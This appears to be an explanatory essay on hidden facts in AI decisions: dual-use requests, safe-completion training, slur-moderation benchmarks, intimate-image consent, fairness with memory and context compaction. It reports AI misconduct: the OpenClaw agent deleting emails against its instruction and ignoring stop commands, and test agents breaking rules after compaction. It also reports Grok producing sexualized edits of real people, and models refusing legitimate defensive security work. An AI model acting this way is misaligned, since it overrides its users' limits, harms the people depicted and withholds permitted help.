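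A short calculation shows how both can be true. Let *p* be the share of senders who would misuse the answer. Let *b* be the average benefit to each of the other senders, and let *h* be the average harm that each misuser does beyond what they would have done without the answer. Answering everyone does more good than harm if

(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *h*

which is the same as

*p* < *b* / (*b* + *h*)

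The answer to the question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas is easy to find elsewhere, so a misuser gains little from it. As an invented figure, *h* might be a fifth of *b*. The limit on *p* is then 1/1.2, or five sixths, so refusing would be the better policy only if at least 834 of 1,000 senders were misusers.

Suppose that a million people ask for a detailed procedure for making a virus more contagious. All but one are honest researchers, and the answer saves each of them a week of work. It gives the remaining sender an extra one-in-ten chance of causing an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, each of whom loses 40 years of life. Answering saves about a million weeks, or 19,000 years, of work, but causes 10,000 deaths on average, or 400,000 lost years of life. The model should refuse, even though any given sender is 99.9999% likely to be honest. Answering would be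 worthwhile only if fewer than about one sender in 21 million would misuse the procedure.

Reassurance from the sender hardly helps here, because even if it made misuse ten times less likely, the odds would be one in ten million, which is still too high. Askell and Carlsmith accept that a model can decline a request because it would be too harmful if the sender's claims were false, even when this sender is telling the truth. They tell the model never to provide serious help toward weapons that could cause mass casualties, whatever such a calculation would show.

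The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of *p*, which is difficult to make because bad actors are rare. Their share can also change, because a model with a reputation for answering dangerous questions will attract people who want to misuse the answers. The mix of senders can also vary with the wording of a request. Askell and Carlsmith want a model to hesitate more over a request for step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home than over a question about which chemicals to keep apart.

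Refusing everyone means refusing many people who have done nothing wrong. When information is almost always harmless but can occasionally be misused, Askell and Carlsmith suggest that a model can decline to give it without judging the user, and acknowledge that they are probably not malicious.

### Limiting what the answer contains

A model can also give part of an answer. In August 2025, OpenAI described a way of training models to do this, called *safe-completions*. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that earlier training had taught models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the intent a prompt seemed to show. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model two differently worded requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. It answered one in full and refused the other, although the details would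 have been equally dangerous either way.

The new training has two stages. In the first, a model receives a prompt together with the relevant safety policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model removes examples with unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompt alone. It learns three types of response:

- a full answer, if the request is harmless
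- a general answer without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but does not ban it
- a refusal that gives a reason and suggests safer alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and learns from a numerical reward. Two graders score each answer from 0 to 1, one for safety (*s*) and one for helpfulness (*h*, which here has nothing to do with harm). The reward is their product:

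*r* = *h* × *s*

A complete but clearly dangerous answer might score 1 × 0 = 0, a curt refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe answer with useful general advice 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore scores highest by helping as much as it safely can. Under OpenAI's revised policy, the safety of an answer to a crime-related request depends on whether it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action.

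Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The models in the first pair differed only in their safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. In the first pair, the new training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones.

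Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared answers to 2,000 prompts. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

The newer model's remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI was testing its own method, and all of these models are now old.

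### Matched requests that differ only in intent

Unrelated prompts make it hard to tell whether a model is responding to intent, because the malicious ones may also be more technical or detailed. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by using 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task. It adds four paraphrases of every dual-use prompt, for a total of 805 prompts. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four students reviewed the results. The paper tests 20 models, which are now behind the best available.

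Their main measure is *triplet safety*, the share of sets in which a model answers all three versions safely. A model that answers each version safely 80% of the time could have a triplet safety from 40% to 80%, depending on how often its failures fall in the same sets. GPT-5.4 and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 answered all three versions safely in more sets.

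Models also remained sensitive to wording. Each set contained five phrasings of one dual-use request, all with the same meaning and ambiguity. On average, models answered all five safely in 53% of sets and all five unsafely in 21%. In the other 25%, they answered some phrasings safely and others unsafely.

Uppaal and colleagues also sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by type. General answers that stayed on the risky topic were unsafe 58% of the time, and direct answers 52% of the time. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it were unsafe 19% of the time. For example, if a user asks how swindlers win an old person's trust, a model might explain how to help a parent recognize a swindler.

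This counts against the idea that leaving out operational detail makes an answer safe, because a general explanation can still reveal a weak point. But the models chose which type of answer to give, and they may have kept to generalities on the most dangerous requests. Making a particular answer more general could therefore still make it safer, despite these figures.

Some failures had little to do with uncertainty about intent. Uppaal and colleagues took dual-use prompts that models had answered unsafely and asked the same models what kind of response was appropriate. Some chose an unrestricted answer, so they had missed the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, more often identified a limited answer or a refusal as appropriate, though they had not given one.

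Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers and was also one of the models tested. On dual-use prompts, its harm scores differed from the average human score by 0.78 points on a four-level scale, while a single human typically differed from the other humans by 0.56. The gap between 58% and 52% is therefore too small to mean much, but the gap between either figure and 19% is probably real.

The sender's intent is also clear in the malicious prompts, whereas people who plan to do harm often hide it. The benchmark is a good test of whether models respond to intent that a sender reveals. The intent is hidden in the dual-use prompts, so a model can do better on them only by choosing an answer that suits both well-meaning and malicious senders.

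### When any useful answer is dangerous

If every answer a model gave were safe to give to anyone, the same reply would be right for a defender and an attacker, and intent would no longer be morally decisive. This is nearly achievable for many requests. GPT-5 answered the question about fireworks by leaving out the figures and pointing to safety standards and the manufacturer's data. A bomber learns little from this answer, and a licensed professional can still get the figures from the manufacturer.

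Limiting what a model outputs doesn't solve the problem when an honest person needs the dangerous details. For 273 of the 430 flaws in CyberDualEval, experts judged that even a minimal proof of concept would give an attacker a powerful tool or a finished attack. These ratings are partly a matter of opinion, since pairs of experts agreed only 82% of the time on whether a case crossed the risk line. But Saebo and colleagues also tested the ratings by asking two models to develop working attacks with and without a proof of concept. In the most dangerous category, a DeepSeek model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks when it had a proof of concept and on 15 when it didn't.

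A maintainer who needs to confirm such a flaw can't use a vaguer version, so the model has to help some attackers or turn away some defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading models for help with critical defensive work, the models refused, and the staff switched to open-weight models that they ran themselves.

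Requests for personal information raise the same problem, even though they involve no technical knowledge. An old friend may want a woman's new address to send her a gift, and a violent former husband may want it to find her. The address would not meet the test in *Blind Refusal*, because it is not dangerous in a completely different context, but it could get her killed if her former husband had it. A model can suggest sending a message through a mutual friend, which leaves the decision to the woman. If the model has to either give the address or withhold it, intent matters just as much as before. In OpenSafeIntent, privacy was one of the two areas where models were least consistently safe, and they also gave little safe help with ambiguous privacy requests.

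OpenAI's policy also gives intent a role. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. This makes sense if intent matters as a predictor of harm, because ordinary information can become dangerous once someone has a target.

When no answer is both safe and useful, a developer can refuse everyone or help only people whose identity and work it has checked. Such checks would exclude many attackers, but the extortionist with a record of earning rewards for reporting security flaws might have passed.

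## Speaker and consent in content moderation

Social media platforms rely heavily on automated systems to decide which posts and pictures may stay up. These systems often receive only a post's words or an image's pixels. But whether a post is an attack can depend on who wrote it, and whether an intimate picture is abusive can depend on whether the person in it agreed to its publication. That person is often not the one who uploaded it.

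### The same slur from different speakers

Scholars call it *reclamation* when members of a group use a slur that targets them as a term of pride or friendship. The philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes two forms. In *pride reclamation*, members present the word as an acceptable name for the group, as many people now do with "queer". In *insular reclamation*, members use the word among themselves as a sign of comradeship, as with the n-word, but it remains unacceptable as a general name for the group.

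A Black teenager might greet a friend online with the n-word, and a white stranger might send the friend the same greeting to humiliate him. A filter that reads only the text can't distinguish the two messages. Data on the writer's race would not always be enough, because members of a group can also use a slur to insult each other. The filter might need information about what the writer meant and how the two people normally talk to each other.

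Quotation and *counter-speech*, which means answering an attack, raise the same problem. A woman who posts an abusive message she received, so that others can see what the sender is like, repeats a slur without attacking anyone. If she replies directly to the sender, the evidence is in the thread, but a system that receives only her post will miss it. Quotation marks don't show why she is repeating the insult, since people also quote insults to spread them.

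### What members of the communities agreed on

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked people in the affected communities to judge 300 such posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (here the slur against gay men). The 21 annotators were Black, LGBTQIA+ or women, depending on the slur, and at least five of them labeled each post. They saw only the text, as a filter does, so several questions told them what to assume about the author.

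The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. A value of 0.80 counts as high.

| Question to annotators | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing an in-group author, which kind of reclamation is this, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
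| Assuming nothing about the author, is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| In what context does the word appear (quotation, counter-speech, sarcasm and so on)? | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Supposing an in-group author, should a moderation model report this as hate speech? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Supposing an out-group author, should it report this? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

These figures are all low. Even when Chance and colleagues merged the two kinds of reclamation into one label, the annotators were unanimous on only 11 to 13% of posts. But the −0.06 for n-word posts by outsiders may be misleading. Alpha can fall to zero when nearly everyone gives the same answer, because the disagreement expected by chance is then very small. These annotators probably wanted to report most such posts.

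For the n-word and the f-word, annotators were generally less willing to report a post if they imagined that a member of the targeted group had written it. Perspective API, an older Google tool that scores text for hostility, can't take the author into account. In effect, it scored n-word posts as if outsiders had written them. Its scores differed from the share of annotators who would report a post by an average of 0.14 when annotators imagined an outsider as the author, and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author.

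Some of its errors had nothing to do with hidden facts. It gave a high score to a post that used the British slang word for cigarettes in describing smoking 20 at once, although the verb made the meaning obvious. Another post paraphrased a line from a song by the rapper Noname without naming the song, but someone who knew the song could recognize the line.

The annotators came from professional networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, and only six to nine people worked on each slur. Chance and colleagues do not claim that the annotators represent their communities. But if a few people with similar jobs disagree this much, a larger and more varied group is unlikely to agree more.

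### Eight moderation systems on the same posts

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight AI systems on the same 300 posts, with Perspective API as a baseline. Four were made for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. The others were the general-purpose models GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildLlama, a model trained on chatbot conversations. Most of these models date from about 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

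A system's label counted as correct if it matched the majority of annotators on the reclamation question. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses by this standard. A program that called everything reclaimed would therefore be right 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation ever did better. Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of lucky agreement:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. For the program that labels everything as reclaimed, both are 0.59, so kappa is 0.

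The systems' kappas ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs and were highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly all were negative, and the highest was Llama 3's, at 0.04. For the f-word, kappas varied by model family, but agreement was still low.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, and nearly all the derogatory ones. It is designed mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, so this result is a reason not to reuse it for social media, but it doesn't show that WildGuard fails at its intended task. LlamaGuard 3 is supposed to flag content that demeans people for characteristics such as race. A friendly greeting between group members doesn't do that, but the system put both reclaimed and derogatory posts in its hate category.

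Chance and Chang then tried a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. It brought the labels of GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 closer to the annotators' majority, but made those of Llama 3 and WildLlama worse. It had a clearer effect on the models' explanations, which had referred to things like emoji, affection and power with the short prompt but now repeated words from the definitions, such as "pride" and "camaraderie", whatever the slur.

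ShieldGemma instead estimates the probability that a text violates a written policy. Chance and Chang added a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. ShieldGemma's F1 score, which combines the share of reclaimed posts a system finds with how often it is right when it calls a post reclaimed, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the estimated probability of a violation also fell for derogatory posts. For the n-word, it fell by 0.15 on reclaimed posts and 0.13 on derogatory ones. The added sentence had mostly made the system more lenient. This helped because the system had been flagging too much, but it would also let more real attacks through.

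Besides changing the definitions, the longer prompt told the models to assume that the author belonged to the group, as the annotators had done when they answered the reclamation question. The short prompt did not, so models given that prompt were answering a different question from the annotators, which probably explains some of the disagreement between them. The experiment can't separate the effect of the definitions from the effect of telling a model who is speaking. A useful follow-up would give models the author's identity without any definitions, to find out how many of their mistakes come from not knowing it.

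### What a correct label could mean

In this test, "reclaimed" means that most annotators would read the post as reclaimed if a member of the group had written it. A platform usually doesn't know whether the author is a member. When annotators judged the posts without assuming anything about the author, 58.5% of their answers were "derogatory". That figure counts individual answers and the earlier 59% counts posts, so the two aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the more common label can depend on what annotators assume about the author.

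What a platform needs is closer to an average over possible authors. Let *m* be the probability, given the text, that the author is a member of the group. Let *r*ᵢ be the share of annotators who would report the post if a member wrote it, and *r*ₒ the share who would report it if an outsider did. The expected share is

*m* × *r*ᵢ + (1 − *m*) × *r*ₒ

Suppose that 10% of people would report a post if a member of the group wrote it, and 90% would report it if an outsider did. If 70% of the people who write such posts are members, the expected share who would report it is 34%. If only 30% are members, the expected share is 66%. A platform that removes posts when this share exceeds half would keep the post in the first case and remove it in the second, even though the text and people's opinions of it are the same in both.

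The platform could try to estimate *m* from someone's profile picture or list of friends, but this means judging individuals by statistics about groups. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities for moderation because it would support surveillance.

Knowing the author's identity would not remove all the disagreement, since the annotators still disagreed when they supposed that the author was a member. Some of that disagreement was about facts. Two annotators gave opposite labels to a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" because one thought it referred to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense, which more context could have settled.

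Other disagreements are about who counts as a member of a group and whose interests come first, and no amount of context about the author would resolve them. One trans interviewee did not feel entitled to use the f-word, regarding it as one that cisgender gay men had reclaimed. The same person doubted whether a platform should remove a post that hurts one reader if removing it harms people who use the word for their own reasons.

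A majority vote discards the disagreement among annotators. If five annotators split three to two, the post gets the same label as one on which all five agree, and the label would flip if one of the three changed their mind. No system could match a randomly chosen annotator on such a post more than 60% of the time. A platform that kept the vote shares could treat a 60% post differently from a unanimous one, though it would still have to choose a cutoff. The low kappas are therefore partly due to unstable labels, though this doesn't excuse a system that flags everything.

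### Why an image does not show consent

*Non-consensual intimate imagery* is the usual name for sexual or nude pictures of adults that someone makes or shares without the consent of the person shown. A couple might post a nude photograph together, or one of them might post it to humiliate the other after they separate. The file can be identical in both cases. A smile is some evidence that the person shown was happy for their partner to take the picture, but agreeing to be photographed does not mean agreeing to have the photograph shared.

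AI-generated pictures give even less evidence of consent, because the person never posed for them. It may also be unclear whether they show a real person. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine et al., 2026) points out that the law requires the person to be identifiable, but existing guidance does not specify how close the likeness must be. Labeling a picture as fake doesn't solve the problem of consent. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) notes that many such pictures already carry a label or watermark saying they are fake, but still damage people's health, reputations and relationships.

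The text posted with a picture can help moderators judge whether the person shown consented. In *Understanding the Complexities of Responsibly Sharing NSFW Content Online* (2025), Jangra, Almahmoud and colleagues searched five sexual communities on Reddit for terms such as "hidden camera", "leak" and "unaware". They found 3,718 posts, and three annotators read each one. At least two annotators judged 298 posts, or 8%, to be non-consensual. A small language model that the researchers trained on these judgments found 86% of such posts.

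That result measures agreement with people who were also guessing from the words. Someone who writes that his wife doesn't know about a photograph may be acting out a fantasy that she shares. A search for suspicious words will also miss someone who really stole the picture, because he has good reason not to mention it.

### Sexual images of children

Children can't consent to sexual images, so investigators can build databases of known abuse images without having to establish consent. Software computes a *hash*, or fingerprint, of each image, and platforms compare it with the hashes of new uploads. This works because a known abuse image is unacceptable wherever it appears. An adult's nude photograph may be welcome on her own page but abusive on a stranger's. Ding and Suresh criticize policy frameworks that treat both kinds of image alike, because methods that work well for images of child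 abuse often depend on this difference.

Some facts can remain hidden from a platform. It may be unable to tell whether someone is 17 or 18, or whether an image is fully synthetic or shows an actual, identifiable child, a distinction that matters in US law. A picture of a naked child is also not always sexual.

In August 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* on a father in San Francisco whose toddler had a painful genital swelling. The family took photographs in 2021 because a nurse had asked for them before a video consultation. The father's phone copied them to his Google account, and Google flagged them as child sexual abuse material, closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore the account.

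The morally decisive fact was why the photographs were taken, not whether the boy had consented, and the doctor's office could have confirmed their purpose. A database of known images could not have helped, because the photographs were new. US platforms must report child sexual abuse material once they become aware of it, so an error like this can lead to police involvement as well as the loss of an account.

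### Requests to Grok about real people

With an image generator, the question of consent arises before a picture exists. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into X. Users can ask it in a public thread to edit a photograph, and it posts the result there.

For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about two million public conversations with Grok from February 19 to March 27, 2026. They could analyze 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. An open model picked out 2,643 that seemed to contain sexualized pictures of real people. One researcher checked them all and confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of the image conversations, in which a user had explicitly asked for such a picture and Grok had complied. X had already announced restrictions on this kind of editing in January.

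Fontana and colleagues used users' descriptions of the person shown to estimate how many of these pictures lacked consent. In 57 cases, users described the person as themselves, and in the other 1,469 as someone else. These descriptions are a *proxy*, an observable sign that is only correlated with the hidden fact. Fontana and colleagues warn that they can't establish consent in any particular case, because a user who writes "me" may have uploaded another person's photograph, and one who writes "her" may have permission.

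The proxy seems fairly good as an estimate for the whole group. Celebrities made up about 24% of the people shown and politicians another 5%, and probably few of them had approved a stranger's request. Private individuals, who could more plausibly be willing partners, made up about 23%, though the model that assigned these roles was right only about half the time. The wording would probably become less informative if Grok started to rely on it, because anyone could then write "me".

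Many requests would also look harmless without the picture. About 60% asked Grok to make someone's clothing more revealing, and 20% asked for a different pose or camera angle. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the whole conversation, including the original and edited photographs, before anything appears in public. This would catch more sexualized pictures of real people, but it would not show who had consented.

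### Asking for removal

A platform that can't tell whether the person in a picture consented can let that person tell it. Under a *notice-and-removal* rule, the person shown reports the picture and the platform takes it down.

The main American rule is the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The Act makes it a crime in certain circumstances to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025). It also requires platforms to remove such an image, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, began enforcing this removal duty on May 19, 2026 (FTC, 2026).

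The National Law Review lists what a request must contain:

- a signature
- enough information to find the image
- a brief statement that the requester believes in good faith that it was not consensual
- contact details

The statement about consent supplies the missing fact of whether the person shown agreed. She usually knows this, so her word is far better evidence than anything in the image. Someone else can also file a request on her behalf.

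But the list does not include proof of the requester's identity or proof that the statement is true. A man could falsely claim to represent a performer who is happy to have her pictures online. His request might look just like an honest one, so the platform would again be unable to tell the two situations apart.

The Act makes it safer for platforms to believe the requester, because it protects them from liability for removing something in good faith, while the FTC's *TIDA Stakeholder Letter* puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation. Suppose that wrongly removing a post costs a platform $10 in lost business, and that it expects the full penalty for wrongly keeping one. It would save money by removing any post whose request had more than about a 1 in 5,300 chance of being genuine. If the FTC penalized only one wrongful refusal in a hundred, the threshold would be about 1 in 54.

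Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that these images do serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". The calculation supports her worry about incentives. She was writing almost a year before the removal duty took effect, so her article is a prediction, not evidence of how platforms have behaved since. The same incentives help victims of real violations, because platforms have little reason to dispute their removal requests.

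In a 2024 audit that Fontana and colleagues describe, researchers reported images to X as non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them in three weeks. X quickly removed images that the researchers reported as copyright violations. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) now invites victims to report to the agency any platform that has not acted within 48 hours.

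Even when a platform removes a picture promptly, the harm has already begun. The person shown has to learn that the picture exists and find it, and other people can copy it in the meantime. Ding and Suresh point out that the work of getting pictures removed falls on victims, who may be afraid to report them or too exhausted to pursue a long process. The FTC encourages platforms to share hashes of images of adults through StopNCII.org, so that other sites can block copies the victim hasn't found. If someone's claim is false, though, those sites could block the picture too.

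Removing images doesn't stop people from making new ones, and as Mai and colleagues note, federal law criminalizes distributing non-consensual images of adults but not creating them. Minnesota goes further and bans services that let users "nudify" pictures of identifiable people, unless doing so takes substantial skill from the user. This ban applies before anyone has to find a picture and complain. In July 2026, xAI sued to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudification apps but agrees with xAI that the law is far too broad and unconstitutional. Blocking edits in advance can also block those made with consent. A service that refused every sexualized edit of a real person would have stopped the 1,469 requests on X about someone else, but also requests from any of the other 57 users who really were asking for pictures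 of themselves.

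## History before the present moment

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguishes two kinds of principles of justice. Under *historical* principles, whether a distribution is just depends on how people came to have what they have. Under *current time-slice* principles, it depends only on the present distribution, for instance on how equal it is.

Suppose a bicycle belonged to Omar last week and is now in his neighbor Lena's garage. She may keep it if Omar gave it to her, but she has to return it if she took it without his permission. A photograph of the garage would look the same either way, and so would a complete list of who has what on their street. A time-slice principle, which considers only who has what now, therefore yields the same verdict in both cases.

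The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* calls Nozick's own theory his historical entitlement doctrine. Under this theory, people are entitled to what they justly acquired when nobody owned it, or justly received from someone entitled to it. Nozick adds a principle for correcting past injustices. The relevant history can be long, because even if Lena paid for the bicycle, she may have bought it from a thief.

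People who reject Nozick's free-market politics may still hold principles that depend on history. Schmidtz (2012), in *Nozick*, notes that a principle can require a particular pattern without being a time-slice principle. One example is paying people according to how hard they have worked, since a snapshot of an office doesn't show who worked hard last year.

The past matters to much more than property. A landlord's software agent may receive two equally good applications for an apartment that the landlord has already promised to one of the applicants by phone. A moderator could fairly suspend an account for a mild insult only if the user had already been warned. A motion-activated security camera may show one man hitting another but not who struck first. Consent is similar, because an earlier yes no longer counts once the person withdraws it.

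### History as evidence

Some consequentialists, who judge each act only by its effects on people's welfare, would say that none of this history matters in itself. Nobody can change the past, so the right thing to do with the bicycle is whatever makes people's lives go best from now on. Perhaps Lena needs it to get to work and Omar hasn't ridden it in years.

But they would still want to know whether Lena stole the bicycle. If she did, she is more likely to steal again, Omar is probably upset, and letting her keep it may encourage other thieves. The man who struck first may be more likely to strike next. A landlord who breaks a promise to a tenant can disappoint someone who has already given up another apartment, and can lose the trust of other tenants.

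These consequentialists and Nozick would disagree even if they knew everything about the present, including everyone's memories and habits. The consequentialists would then not need to know anything more about the past to decide what to do, because any past event that can still affect the future has left some trace in the present. On Nozick's view, they would still need to know how Lena got the bicycle. A common test case is a promise to a dying man that nobody else heard. If breaking it would do slightly more good than keeping it, these consequentialists would break it, and many other people think that would be wrong.

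No deployed AI system knows nearly that much about the present. On either view, it often needs to find out what happened.

### Why fairness needs a memory

A process has the *Markov property* if knowing its past would not improve a prediction made from its present state. Chess nearly has this property. The positions of the pieces and whose turn it is determine almost every legal move, but they don't show whether a player may still castle, which depends on whether the king or the rook has moved. Chess programs therefore store castling rights along with the position.

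A system that responds only to the present state can't distinguish between two histories that end in the same state, so it can't reliably follow a rule that depends on the past.

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) shows that whether a decision is fair can depend on what happened before it. In one example, two countries each receive 40,000 vaccines over four months. One plan sends 10,000 a month to each country. The other sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B, which leaves people in country B unprotected for the first two months. To detect this, someone has to check along the way and remember the earlier shipments.

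They also use doughnuts, which disappear as soon as someone receives them. Suppose a baker hands out one doughnut a minute to two children, Ana and Bo. The state is always two children and one fresh doughnut, so a baker with no memory can only choose a fixed probability of giving the next one to Ana. If the baker always picks Ana, Bo gets nothing. Tossing a coin is fair on average, but it gives an even split only 37.5% of the time after four doughnuts and 16% of the time after 24. A baker who remembers who got the last doughnut can alternate, which makes the split even after every second doughnut.

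Alamdari and colleagues compare such outcomes by adding one to each person's tally, multiplying the results, and using the logarithm of the product as the score. After four doughnuts, the product is 3 × 3 = 9 if they were split evenly and 5 × 1 = 5 if Ana got all four.

Their solution is to add a memory to the state and update it after every action:

*m*ₜ₊₁ = μ(*m*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

Here *m* is the memory, *a* the action, *s* the resulting state and μ the rule for updating the memory. For doughnuts, μ could add one to the tally of whoever has just eaten. The researchers prove that a finite memory is enough only if a machine with a fixed number of internal states could work out how well each person has done. Such a machine can track whose turn it is but not a tally that grows forever. In practice, a task may end before the tally outgrows the memory.

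The FairQCM algorithm learns how good each action is for each combination of state and memory. Trying every combination would be slow, so after each real step the algorithm also calculates what would have happened with other memories. If the baker gives Ana a doughnut when she is ahead 3 to 1, the algorithm can calculate what the same gift would have scored if she had been behind 5 to 0. This needs no further trials, because the tally doesn't affect who comes to the counter.

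Alamdari and colleagues tested FairQCM in a simulated doughnut shop with five customers who came and went, and in a simulated bank that lent to two groups while aiming for a 10% profit. FairQCM learned fairer policies than the other methods they tried, including ones that had the same memory but did not make these extra calculations. In the bank, all the methods met the profit target. These were small simulations, though, and the researchers knew in advance which part of the past mattered. If the baker had promised the last doughnut to Bo, for example, a tally of doughnuts would not record that promise.

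### Letting old events fade

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, argue that ever-growing tallies make fair policies hard to learn over long periods. They propose giving older events less weight. At each step, the record *Z* of what someone has received becomes

*Z*ₜ = γ × *Z*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

where *u*ₜ is the benefit the person has just received and γ is a number from 0 to 1. A γ of 1 gives a perfect tally and a γ of 0 keeps nothing from the past. For any γ below 1, the record can't grow beyond the largest possible single benefit divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9 and at most one doughnut per round, it never exceeds 10, and a doughnut loses half its weight in about seven rounds.

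In Kumar and Yeoh's simulation, a program gave out two items per round among ten people. Two of them always got a lot of value from the items, so a program that considered only the current round would keep choosing them. With a perfect record of past rounds, the program learned to be fair in runs of up to about 500 rounds, but at 10,000 rounds it was no fairer than a program without memory. Programs whose records of older rounds faded could still learn fair policies in the longest runs. The best decay factor, γ, depended on the fairness measure, but 0.99 worked well on both measures used.

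Any computer can store a count of 10,000, so this is a limit on what the program could learn. One of Alamdari and colleagues' comparison methods stored only how far each person was ahead of the worst-off, which might avoid some of the difficulty.

Kumar and Yeoh also think perfect tallies can be unfair. In their example, Alice is alone for ten rounds and Bob joins in the eleventh. A program that equalizes totals may then favor Bob for a long time, although Alice took nothing from him. Giving older rounds less weight shortens this period. But the period would shrink just as much if Alice had locked Bob out for those ten rounds, even though he would then have a good claim to catch up. The tallies are the same in both cases, so a record of tallies alone can omit the fact that decides whether Bob deserves more.

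### Instructions that drop out of memory

An AI system may lack a fact about the past because nobody supplied it. For example, a better memory wouldn't help a landlord's AI agent recall a phone call it was never told about. The agent would have to learn about the call from the landlord or the rental applicant.

Other facts are split across sessions. A customer might tell a support agent on Monday that a manager has promised her a refund, and find on Thursday that a new session has no record of it. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, who says memory in many agents is "either nonexistent or fragile." A record shared across sessions would help, provided the agent searches it.

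A system can also receive a fact and then lose it during a single task. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its *context window*. When an agent's record of a task grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary, a step developers call *compaction*. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the model no longer receives anything the summary leaves out.

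In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described an apparent case of this. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest emails to archive or delete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes the rest of her instruction: "don't action until I tell you to." The workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue said the agent lost her instruction in the process. It started deleting emails, and she had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone.

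Reports differ on how many emails the agent deleted, and whether it deleted any. Goldman writes that it deleted the entire inbox, and Windows Central reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it reportedly tried to delete them.

Yue's explanation, that the agent lost her earlier instruction, is plausible but may be incomplete. She had tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one. She also said that the agent ignored repeated commands to stop, which that loss would not explain. The agent later wrote that it had broken her rule, but it was replying to her complaint, so this doesn't show that the rule was still in its context when it deleted the emails.

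Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested the explanation by giving a similar task to an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, they told it to continue but did not authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary kept the instruction to wait in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%).

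In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) studied seven models and found nearly the same rate. The models broke a rule in 38% of cases when the summary had left it out, and never when the summary had kept it.

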